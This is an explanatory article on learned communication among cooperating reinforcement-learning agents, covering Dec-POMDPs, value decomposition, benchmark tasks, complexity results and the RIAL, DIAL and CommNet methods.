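# Learned communication among cooperating reinforcement-learning agents: messages, incentives, graph attention and their effect on coordination

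## The cooperative learning problem and the tasks used to study it

Learned communication is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several computer-controlled agents improve their behaviour together by trial and error. The agents may be simulated robots, cars at a junction or units in a video game. Each perceives only part of its surroundings, but they can send one another numbers or symbols through a channel. The meaning of these messages develops during training rather than being set by a programmer. Messages that improve the agents' joint behaviour bring more reward, so the agents learn to use them.

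Researchers began to train communication channels between agents with deep neural networks around 2016, and surveys now compare dozens of methods. The usual argument for these channels is that communication improves coordination. For that to be true, one agent must have information that a teammate lacks and that is relevant to what the teammate should do. Training must also find a way to encode this information, and the team must do better than it could without communicating.

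### From one learner to a team

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning involves a single agent. At each time step the agent perceives the state s of its environment, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the return: the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, on which much of the field builds, keeps a Q-value for every state and action. This is an estimate of the return that follows from taking the action now and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

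Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate, which uses one more step of experience, and the old one. In large problems a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. An agent that cannot see the whole state instead uses its history h of observations and actions, which a recurrent network usually compresses into a memory that it updates at each step.

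A toy task called Hallway shows how working in a team changes the learning problem. In the version in *MUTE* (2026), four agents stand in separate corridors of lengths 4, 6, 8 and 10. At each step, an agent moves left, moves right or stays. The team earns a reward only if all four reach position 0 on the same step. If any agent gets there early, the episode (one run of the task) ends without a reward. Each agent sees only its own position, so an agent three steps from the goal can't see that it should wait for a teammate nine steps away. *M2I2* (2025) uses the same corridors with random starting places and a shared reward of 1.

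The standard model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | four agents |
| S | the possible states of the world | all combinations of four positions |
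| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | left, right, stay |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a (one action per agent) turns state s into s′ | each agent moves as it chose |
| R(s, a) | the one reward that the whole team shares | 1 for arriving together, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | its own position |
| O | the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to | each agent always sees its position correctly |
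| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 20 in *MUTE* |
| γ | the discount factor | a setting of the experiment |

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy πᵢ(hᵢ) per agent that maps the agent's own history to an action. Relying only on local histories makes the problem hard, because each policy has to work across every situation the teammates might be in. For four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps, Amato's formula gives roughly 10^23,500,000 joint policies. Finding the best one is NEXP-complete, so exact solution is impractical for all but tiny problems, and researchers settle for learning good policies from experience.

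The obvious way to do that is to have every agent run Q-learning alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so their behavior changes. Suppose a Hallway agent learns that pausing for two steps usually works, given how its teammates move at the time. A thousand episodes later, they move differently, so the same pause at the same position leads to a different result, even though the corridors have not changed. This is called non-stationarity. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes an environment with fixed rules, and Amato notes that independent learners may never converge.

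Partial observability adds a further difficulty, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call spurious reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. An agent may move sensibly and still receive zero reward because a teammate, exploring at random, blundered into the goal. With only its limited view, the agent takes its own move to be the mistake.

A team can fail to coordinate even when each agent's Q-values are perfectly accurate. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a passage will get past each other if both keep right or both keep left, but will collide otherwise. Each robot's Q-values rate left and right equally, so neither robot can tell from them which side the other will pick. The robots can avoid this problem with an arbitrary convention, such as always keeping right, or with a message.

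### Training together, acting apart

Most methods soften these problems with centralised training and decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use the true state and all the agents' observations and actions. At run time each agent has only its own policy and inputs. The term is loose, and Amato knows of no formal definition. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, point out that the classical form assumes agents do not communicate at run time. Methods with messages relax this assumption, so that an agent acts on what it observes and the messages it receives. Centralised training does not give an agent the information it lacks when it acts. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore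 argues that coordination under this scheme still relies heavily on sharing information.

A team can also be trained as a single agent that picks everyone's action, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents with three actions each have 81 joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues also describe a "lazy agent" problem. In a two-player football team that shares a reward for goals, the weaker player's shots tend to lower the team's return, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

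Their remedy, value decomposition networks (VDN), gives each agent its own Q-network and treats the team's value as the sum:

Qₜₒₜ(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training compares this total with the team reward plus the discounted total at the next step, and backpropagates the error through the sum into every network. No agent receives its own reward, so the individual Qᵢ need not predict any real return; it is a score that ranks agent i's actions. Raising any one term raises the sum, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own top-scoring action, and the agents can choose their actions separately after training.

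A sum of individual agents' scores cannot represent every team reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. In any sum of two individual scores, the values of (A, A) and (B, B) must add up to the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A), but here the totals are 8 and 2. The closest sum by least squares puts (B, B) at 6.5 instead of 8. If the agents first choose between this game and another that always gives 7, a team relying on that estimate will choose the other game and miss the reward of 8.

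Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a learned mixing network under one condition:

∂Qₜₒₜ / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The team's value may bend and curve, but it may never fall when an individual Q-value rises. Non-negative weights in the mixing network enforce this, and further networks compute those weights from the true state. All of that machinery is disposable once training ends. Each agent's favourite action still forms part of the team's favourite joint action, and QMIX can represent the game above exactly. What it cannot represent exactly is a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Changing the 0 to a 2 is enough: A becomes the best answer to A, while B remains the best answer to B. (QMIX still finds the best pair in this small case.)

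Missing information imposes a different limit. If an agent's history looks the same in two states that call for different actions, its Q-values will rank the actions wrongly in one of them. No mixing network can correct this, because the agent needs another input to tell the states apart.

### Where a message enters

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, write the loop in symbols. At each time step agent i does five things:

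1. It observes oᵢ.
2. It encodes a message mᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ) from the observation and its internal memory hᵢ.
3. It sends the message to some or all of its teammates.
4. It combines the messages that reach it into one summary, cᵢ = gᵢ({mⱼ}).
5. It chooses an action from its policy πᵢ(oᵢ, cᵢ).

The environment then changes, the team collects its reward and the loop starts again. Typically f and π are neural networks, and g may be one too, so training can adjust the whole chain. Depending on the design, a message arrives in time for the receiver's current action or one step later. Amato explains that one can add the messages to the action and observation sets and subtract any penalty for sending them from the reward. The result is an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so no new theory is needed.

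Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues identify four choices that a designer must make. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) splits these more finely as part of a list of nine. The designer can fix each of the four by hand or let the agents learn it.

- **Content.** An agent may send its raw observation, a learned encoding of its history, or the action it intends to take.
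- **Timing and addressee.** It may broadcast at every step, speak only to agents nearby, or use a gate, a learned switch that decides whether a message goes out. Some systems route everything through a proxy, a central node that takes no actions in the task itself.
- **Combination.** The receiver can lay messages end to end, which loses nothing but lengthens the input with every extra teammate. It can average them, which treats every sender alike, or weight them, sometimes with a graph neural network (a network that works on nodes and the links between them).
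- **Use.** The summary usually becomes an extra input to the policy, to the value function or to both. A few methods add it directly to the receiver's Q-values.

Hallway can be completely solved with a hand-written protocol. At every step, each agent broadcasts its distance from the goal and moves only if that distance equals the largest distance broadcast, so all four agents arrive together. Learned communication aims to find an equally good protocol without being told what it is.

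### The test tasks

A few small games recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in what information an agent lacks but a teammate has. In Hallway, the missing information is a teammate's distance from the goal, although agents could also succeed through a fixed habit, such as waiting beside the goal until an agreed step. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) uses a version with groups, in which a group earns 1 when its members arrive together, but the team loses 0.5 if both groups arrive at once. Agents then need to know where their own group's members are and what the other group is about to do.

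Level-based foraging takes place on a grid containing food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents next to an item can collect it only if they try at the same time and their combined levels at least equal the item's. The reward increases with the item's level. When agents' sight is limited, one may find an item it cannot collect alone while a teammate with a high enough level to help is elsewhere.

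In the grid version of Predator-Prey that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues describe, predators with a short range of vision search for a prey that does not move. A predator that finds it stays there and collects a positive reward until the episode ends, and the reward is higher when more predators arrive. The first predator to find the prey therefore knows the location that the others need. Scores from this version are not comparable with those from the version in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), where six learning predators chase two scripted prey among three obstacles and receive a bonus of 10 for each catch.

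In Traffic Junction, cars enter a crossing at random times, each with a route to follow, and at every step a car either advances or brakes. Collisions carry a large penalty, and a small penalty that grows with time on the road discourages cars from standing still. A car with a narrow view needs information about cars it cannot see, including where they will turn.

In Speaker-Listener, the speaker sees which of several coloured landmarks is the target but cannot move. The listener can move and sees the landmarks, but doesn't know which one is the target. Both receive a reward that rises as the listener gets closer to the target. Of these tasks, this one isolates communication most clearly, because the speaker can only send messages.

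*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, the largest of the common tests, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Its 14 scenarios are battles, without the game's economy or base-building. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Each unit can see within a radius of 9 and shoot within a radius of 6. It observes the distance, relative position, health and type of the units in sight, and cannot tell a teammate out of sight from a dead one. By default the team earns reward for damage, kills and winning. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives the usual bonuses as 10 per kill and 200 per victory. The main measure of performance is the share of battles won.

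A SMAC unit may have information that its teammates lack, such as the position of an enemy they cannot see or the target it is about to attack. Sharing targets can help units concentrate fire on one enemy at a time without wasting shots on one that is already about to die. The standard maps may not require messages, however. The original rules confine each unit to its own history at test time, and *SMACv2* (2022) describes the units as having no explicit means of communication. Researchers who study messages therefore add a channel, and some choose maps where communication is clearly needed. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) includes two such maps. In one, two ground units called Roaches must hunt down enemy Reapers whose position only a flying scout, the Overseer, knows. In the other, a squad of Banelings,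 which attack by exploding, can stay silent and rely on the Overseer to report where the enemy is.

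## When a message can improve a team's decisions

The claim that communication improves coordination depends on five premises:

1. A teammate knows or controls something that the agent does not.
2. Knowing it would change the agent's best action.
3. Training can find a protocol, a shared agreement on what senders encode and how receivers act on it.
4. The message reaches the right receiver at an acceptable cost.
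5. The gain survives real channels and new partners.

The first two are properties of the task, so one can check them without training any networks, by comparing how well the best possible team does with and without messages.

### Sharing information and agreeing on a choice

Suppose a sender sees the result of a fair coin toss and a receiver does not. Each player names a side, and the team earns 10 if both name the side that came up, otherwise nothing. Without messages, the sender is always right but the receiver has to guess, so the expected return is 5. A one-bit message, 0 for heads and 1 for tails, raises the expected return to 10, a gain of 5.

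If the receiver has its own view of the coin, which is right 90 per cent of the time, the team earns 9 without any message, so the same bit is worth only 1. The figures would be the same if the receiver knew, without seeing it, that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, because it could always guess heads. If the receiver sees the coin perfectly, the bit is worth nothing.

Next, change the rule so that any matching pair of answers earns 10, whatever the coin shows. Each player's best action now depends only on what the other player does. Partners who trained together need no message: they can settle on a convention during training, such as always naming heads, and earn 10 every time. Two strangers, each with a habit picked at random, match half the time and earn 5 on average. A message such as "I will name tails" would be worth 5 to the strangers and nothing to the trained pair. (The strangers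 would still have to read it the same way, and a shared language is itself a convention.)

The coin game requires sharing information, and the matching game requires agreeing on a choice. Agents that train together can learn a convention for which side to pick, so they don't need a message about it, but training can't teach the receiver to predict how the next coin will land. In experiments, a team with messages may therefore beat a team without them only because the second team hasn't yet learned a good convention. A convention that works perfectly between agents that trained together can also fail with a new partner.

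Many tasks involve some of both. In Hallway, each agent's distance from the goal is private information, but the agents can also succeed without messages by always entering the goal on an agreed step. Reporting the distances then saves a few steps on some runs, which helps only if finishing sooner raises the team's return.

### Putting a number on a message

*When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to differences in belief. An agent's belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given everything it has observed. Agents that observe different parts of the world hold different beliefs, so they can resolve some of each other's uncertainty. But a difference in belief isn't enough to make a message useful. In the matching game, the sender again knows how the coin landed and the receiver doesn't, yet telling the receiver doesn't help.

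Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, therefore measure a message by its effect on the receiver's decision. For a message mᵢ from agent i to agent j, they define

ΔQⱼ(mᵢ) = maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, mᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, ∅, a)

where oⱼ is the receiver's observation and ∅ is an empty message. This is the receiver's best Q-value with the message minus its best Q-value without it. In the original coin game it is 10 − 5 = 5. A message that leaves the best Q-value unchanged scores zero, however much information it carries.

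The score should be averaged over the messages that might arrive, because a message carrying bad news can lower the Q-value even as it improves the decision. Suppose a team guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 10 for correctly naming heads, 2 for correctly naming tails, and nothing for a wrong answer. Without a message, the receiver always names heads, and the team earns 5 on average. The message "heads" then scores 10 − 5 = 5. The message "tails" scores 2 − 5 = −3, although it helped, since the team would otherwise have earned nothing on that toss. The average of the two scores, 1, is the true value of the channel.

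Amoh and colleagues also give a lower bound on what a team gains from communication. It uses a quantity Iᵢ, the coordination information gap, which measures how much the full state would tell agent i about its own best action beyond what it can already see. The bound is

gain ≥ Δₘᵢₙ / (1 − γ) × Σᵢ max(Iᵢ − log 2, 0) / log |Aᵢ|

Here Δₘᵢₙ is the reward lost by a wrong action, γ is the discount factor and |Aᵢ| is the number of actions available to agent i. The guaranteed gain is larger when an agent's view leaves out more about what the agent should do. But the bound is loose. For the coin, I is exactly log 2, so the bound is zero although the real gain is 5. If a six-sided die replaces the coin, the bound is about 6.1 and the real gain about 8.3. The sum also makes sense only where each agent's mistake reduces the team's reward separately. With two uninformed players who must both name the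 die's number, the sum would be 12.3, more than the 10 at stake.

Amoh and colleagues' test environment, a simulated hospital, satisfies both premises by design. Three specialists treat 100 patients, and each sees only the risk factors in their own specialty. A cardiologist treating a neurological patient therefore has to choose how intensively to treat without knowing the patient's neurological risk factors. Amoh and colleagues prove that the loss from not communicating grows with the size of the hidden risks and with the chance that a patient gets the wrong specialist. Their method's reward was between −70 and −30 per episode, compared with about −200 for OMD, the method it extends. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because the new method also makes agents choose their actions in turn and trains them differently.

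### Asking an unfamiliar teammate

Agents can often learn what they need by watching a teammate, in which case a message only saves time. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) calculated the value of asking a question in this situation when agents cooperate with partners they have never trained with. In their task, a robot must bring the right tool to a worker at one of several workstations, but it does not know which station the worker is heading for. It can watch the worker move, or it can take time to ask, "Is your goal one of these stations?"

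The value of a question q is the expected cost of finishing the task without asking, minus the expected cost after hearing the answer:

V(q) = E[cost] − Σᵣ P(r) E[cost | r]

The sum is over the possible answers r, each weighted by its probability. The fetcher should ask only if V(q) exceeds the penalty for asking the question.

A question can have value only while the worker's movements still fit more than one goal and the fetcher's next move depends on which goal it is. In one of the paper's examples, a teammate walks towards one of two goals, and its movements will reveal which one by step 5 at the latest. The other agent has to go to the remaining goal. If its two routes separate at step 4, it may benefit from asking at step 4 or 5. If they separate only at step 7, it never needs to ask, because it will have seen which goal the teammate chose by then.

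Even inside that window, a question may be wasted if the teammate is very likely to reveal its goal on the next step. Macke and colleagues therefore compute the expected number of steps until the teammate does something that fits only one of the goals, rather than the largest possible number. They tested the resulting planner on 100 random layouts of a 20 × 20 grid with 50 workstations and 5 toolboxes. It consistently beat a fetcher that never asked and waited whenever it was unsure. When long questions carried no greater penalty than short ones, the planner did about as well as simpler rules for choosing questions, but it did much better than them as the penalty for each station named in a question increased. It also asked 23 per cent fewer questions at the highest penalty than at the lowest.

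The worker in these experiments is unfamiliar only in that the fetcher doesn't know its goal. The fetcher understands the worker's answers perfectly, and the worker always tells the truth. The planner also knows the layout and assumes that the worker takes the shortest route. Macke and colleagues thus show that information about a stranger's goal can be worth asking for when the agents already share a language. They don't test whether two strangers can find such a language.

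### Why free communication creates a single decision-maker

Finding a team's best strategy, with or without messages, becomes computationally hard as the numbers of agents and steps grow. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) shows that the difficulty depends on what the agents observe and on the penalty for sending messages. Its model, COM-MTDP, resembles a Dec-POMDP with an added set of messages for each agent. The reward has one part for actions and one for messages, and the message part is never positive, so messages can help only by changing what the agents do.

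Pynadath and Tambe asked how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward within a given number of steps. Their answers use four complexity classes. A computer can solve problems in P in time polynomial in the problem's size, and can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time to solve. For problems in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Each entry below is "complete" for its class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

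| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Only their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even their combined observations leave doubt | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference to performance in the top and bottom rows, where the agents have nothing to tell each other because they all see everything or all see nothing. Messages are useful in the two middle rows, where each agent has a different part of the information.

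A simple argument explains the drop in difficulty in those rows. Suppose that every agent can broadcast its full observation at each step, instantly, without errors and without reducing the team's reward. Sharing everything is then at least as good as any other way of communicating. If a policy that shared less earned a reward of K, a fully informed team could earn K too, because each agent could work out what its teammates would have sent under that policy and act as if it had received only those messages.

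After such a broadcast, every agent has the same history of joint observations. Each agent can apply the same rule to map this history to a joint action, then carry out its own part. The team therefore faces the same problem as a single agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is PSPACE-complete. If the combined observations also reveal the state, it becomes a fully observed Markov decision process, which is P-complete.

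The argument assumes that the agents share the rule as well as the observations. Pynadath and Tambe satisfy this assumption by constructing the team's policies jointly and making the model common knowledge. Without a shared rule, two strangers in the matching game could exchange all their observations and still earn only 5, because they could not work out from them which side to pick.

### When sharing has a price

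When sending a message carries a penalty, agents have to work out when a message is worth sending. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, first published in 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that, for every class of problem they considered, this is as hard in the worst case as having no messages at all. They also proved that no language beats exchanging observations if the combined observations reveal the state and all messages carry the same penalty. This result does not hold when the penalties differ. For example, two robots trying to meet might do better to send one coordinate, or their distance from a known landmark, if doing so carries a smaller penalty than sending their full positions.

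An older teamwork system, STEAM, used a rule of thumb for the price. An agent that sees that the team has reached its goal tells the others if

τ × Cₘₜ > C꜀

where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, Cₘₜ is the cost of their carrying on regardless and C꜀ is the cost of the message. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends more messages than necessary in a significant range of tasks. Their exact version of the test compares the team's expected rewards with and without the message, over all possible sequences of states and observations. With 10 states, 5 joint observations and 10 steps, that can mean about 10¹⁷ sequences for one decision.

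Learning makes the problem harder because the agents don't start with a model of the task. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, looked for conditions that make the joint learning of actions and messages tractable. An information structure describes who knows what, and when. It is quasi-classical if, whenever agent A's action influences agent B, B knows what A knew when it acted. A team whose members learn each other's observations one step late can meet this condition, because A's action affects what B faces on the next step, and by then B has received A's observation.

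Without this property, B has to guess why A made its move, and A has a reason to choose moves partly for what they reveal to B. Liu and colleagues prove that learning to communicate is then PSPACE-hard in general, even under several other favourable assumptions. When sending messages carries a high penalty, the agents can't share enough information to restore the property.

A quasi-classical structure does not suffice either, since new messages can break it. Liu and colleagues add four conditions:

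- The team's joint observations must reveal enough about the state.
- An agent may share private information, but its choice of what to share must depend only on what everybody already knows.
- Agents must not share or rely on past actions that had no effect on the state.
- The observations of an agent's teammates must still distinguish between different beliefs about the state when its own are left out.

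Dropping any of the last three conditions makes the problem NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. When all four hold and the agents can also solve each single-step decision efficiently, several patterns of sharing allow learning in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

The restriction on choosing what to share is severe. It rules out an agent that sends a message because it has just seen something unusual, which is what a learned gate is usually for. The hardness proof shows only that no efficient method can find the best such gate in every task (unless P = NP), and not that these gates fail in practice.

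### What the worst case leaves open

A complexity class describes the hardest tasks of a given kind, so it does not indicate whether a particular task is hard or how much reward messages would add. Pynadath and Tambe point out that cutting off all of a team's sensors lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP, though one would expect the team to perform worse. Even a P-complete problem can be impractical to solve if it has an enormous number of states.

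In an easy case described by Goldman and Zilberstein, two robots on a grid can't see each other, their moves sometimes fail, and they want to meet as soon as possible. If there is only one possible meeting place, each robot should head for it by its own quickest route, whatever has happened to the other. The task splits into two single-agent problems, so a message about a delay doesn't help. With several possible meeting places, the same message could help, because the robots might do better to change their destination.

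Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, measured how much the value of communication varies between tasks. In semi-decentralised control, agents can share information only some of the time, and their chances may depend on where they are and what they do. Agents in contact pool their memories and follow a joint policy, while the others act alone. The model covers teams that always or never communicate, as well as messages that are delayed or carry a penalty. Solving it is NEXP-complete in the worst case, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

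A search algorithm that was given the rules of each task in advance computed optimal policies for several small tasks. Because these policies achieve the best possible returns, the differences between the columns come from communication, not from how well the agents were trained.

| Task | Steps | Never share | Share in some situations | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
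| FireFighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| BoxPushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars, contact at survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars, contact at drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening a door. Each hears only unreliable clues, so pooling them quadruples the return. In FireFighting, constant sharing improves the return by about 1 per cent. In the Mars task, where the agents communicate can matter as much as whether they do. Over six steps, communication at the drill sites brings almost the full benefit, while communication at the survey sites brings none.

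In the evacuation task, aircraft and boats carry patients to hospital. Messages add almost nothing to the team's return over six steps but double it over seven. With eight steps, the team that never shares reaches a return of 8.03, so messages may simply let the team complete a joint transfer earlier. In tasks of this kind, the measured value of communication depends heavily on how many steps the experimenter allows.

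An optimal policy never does worse with more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need, but a learned or approximate policy can do worse. Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on a version of Tiger and on Grid3x3, another small benchmark, and compared full sharing with a baseline in which observations arrive one step late. In Tiger over ten steps, full sharing raised the average return from 3.31 to 3.87. In Grid3x3 it raised the return from 0.14 to 0.48 over four steps, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.15 over ten. Agents that incurred a small penalty per message, and so had to be selective, reached 1.03 on the same ten-step task, net of penalties. The loss under full sharing must therefore come from the algorithm. A likely cause is that the algorithm keeps only a shortened record of the shared history, and that history grows faster when the agents share everything.

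## How agents learn what a message should say

The planning algorithms described above know the rules of a task and choose the sender's reports and the receiver's responses together. Learning agents start without knowing what to report or how to respond to a report. For the third premise to hold, training has to teach them both, since neither is useful without the other.

### Why reward alone teaches a protocol poorly

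In the coin game, a sender sees the result of a fair coin toss and a receiver has to name the side that came up. Early in training, the sender picks 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the result. The receiver then earns 5 on average whether it follows the message, does the opposite or ignores it. If the receiver ignores the message, the sender also earns 5 on average, whichever symbol it sends. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so random messages and a receiver that ignores them form an equilibrium.

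With a fair coin this equilibrium is fragile. If the sender happens to send 1 slightly more often for tails, the receiver gains a little by following the message, and the sender then gains by being more consistent. But Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the equilibrium is stable in tasks where one fixed behaviour is clearly best without messages.

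A biased coin shows why. If it lands heads nine times in ten, a receiver without messages should always name heads. Suppose the sender's symbol matches the coin with probability p. On receiving "tails", the receiver should switch only if

0.1 × p > 0.9 × (1 − p)

which means p > 0.9. Until the sender is right more than nine times in ten, the receiver does best to ignore it, and while the receiver ignores it, nothing pushes the sender towards that accuracy. Many algorithms make this worse by adding a bonus for random behaviour, which keeps agents trying new actions but also pushes the sender's messages back towards noise.

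### Two answers from 2016: trial and error, or a gradient

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training a communication protocol. One of them, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as another action. Each agent has a recurrent Q-network whose inputs include the agent's observation, its memory and the messages from the previous step. The network outputs one set of Q-values for moves in the environment and another for messages. The agent usually picks the move and message with the highest Q-values, but occasionally picks at random. Q-learning updates both sets of values from the team's reward.

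RIAL gives the sender very little feedback. The reward that follows a message depends on both the message and how the receiver interpreted it, and it doesn't show what any other message would have achieved. A sender that finds a useful message will abandon it if the receiver responds wrongly.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) replaces much of this trial and error with a gradient. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number m, which goes straight into the receiver's network. The receiver estimates a Q-value, and the learning algorithm compares this estimate with its target to get an error δ. Backpropagation then calculates how δ² would change if m changed slightly, and carries the result back across the channel into the sender's weights θ:

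∂δ²/∂θ = ∂δ²/∂m × ∂m/∂θ

The sender can use the gradient to adjust its message without trying the alternatives. If the message affects the receiver's later messages, the gradient also passes back through those. The gradient doesn't directly raise the reward, but it helps the receiver predict the value of its actions more accurately and therefore choose better ones.

Foerster and colleagues show the difference in a small game. The sender sees a bit s₁, the receiver sees a bit s₂ and picks an action a, and the team's reward is

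r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a)

The receiver needs both bits to know which action earns +1. Before the agents have a protocol, every message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so RIAL's average correction to the sender is zero. DIAL multiplies each outcome by the receiver's sensitivity to the message, ∂Q/∂m. This sensitivity varies with the receiver's observation and action even in an untrained network, so the positive and negative terms do not cancel.

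The tasks allowed only discrete messages, such as single bits, and a gradient cannot pass through a switch that jumps from 0 to 1. DIAL therefore uses two versions of the channel:

- In training, the receiver gets logistic(m + noise), where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ.
- At run time, the receiver gets 1 if m is above 0, and otherwise 0.

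With noise of σ = 2, a message near 0 can come out almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the receiver can't rely on it. A message of 10 still comes out close to 1, and a message of −10 close to 0. The sender reduces the receiver's error by moving its outputs to these extremes, so replacing them with bits then loses little information. Foerster and colleagues found that the noise was essential for successful training.

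The first test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a guard takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The visitor can see and change the switch, and may announce that everyone has visited the room. The team scores 1 if the announcement is true and −1 if it is false. The switch is therefore a one-bit message to the next visitor. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. In the protocol DIAL learned, the switch showed from the third day whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

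With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all agents shared one set of network weights. RIAL with separate weights did no better than a team without messages. Shared weights help because all agents encode and decode messages by the same rules from the start, and every agent's experience improves both sets of rules.

In the second test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. Each could send one bit per step for four steps, which gives 16 possible codes for ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code and reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn. But DIAL needs access to the receiver's network during training, so it suits a team that one developer trains in a simulator rather than agents that learn separately.

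### CommNet and the cost of averaging

Also in 2016, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dispensed with symbols altogether. Their method, CommNet, treats the whole team as one large network in which each agent j has a vector of numbers hⱼ. In each round of communication, an agent receives the average of its teammates' vectors and updates its own:

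cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) × Σₖ≠ⱼ hₖ

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

J is the number of agents, and f is a learned network that they all share. Because averaging is differentiable, backpropagation can train what the agents send as well as how they respond. The average doesn't depend on the order of the agents or require a fixed team size, so cars can join and leave a junction during an episode.

However, an average hides who sent what. If each message is a single number, teammates reporting positions 2 and 8 produce the same average as two teammates at position 5. A longer vector can avoid this by using different components for different positions, but the agents have to learn such a code. Averaging also dilutes a lone warning, which among ten cars arrives at a ninth of its original strength. In Traffic Junction, the trained cars coped by mostly staying quiet. Many of their message vectors were close to zero, and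 the signal was stronger from one location on each approach road.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a team that did not communicate and with a team that learned discrete symbols by trial and error. The table shows the percentage of 40-step episodes with at least one collision, averaged over five training runs.

| Type of network | No messages | Symbols learned by trial | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
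| Without memory | 20.6 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Simple recurrent network | 19.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 9.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The symbols reduced failures by 1 to 5 percentage points, which is small given how much the runs varied. CommNet reduced them by 8 to 18 points. Memory alone more than halved the silent team's failure rate. On a harder map with four connected junctions, CommNet lowered the failure rate only from 26.9 to 22.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for both teams.

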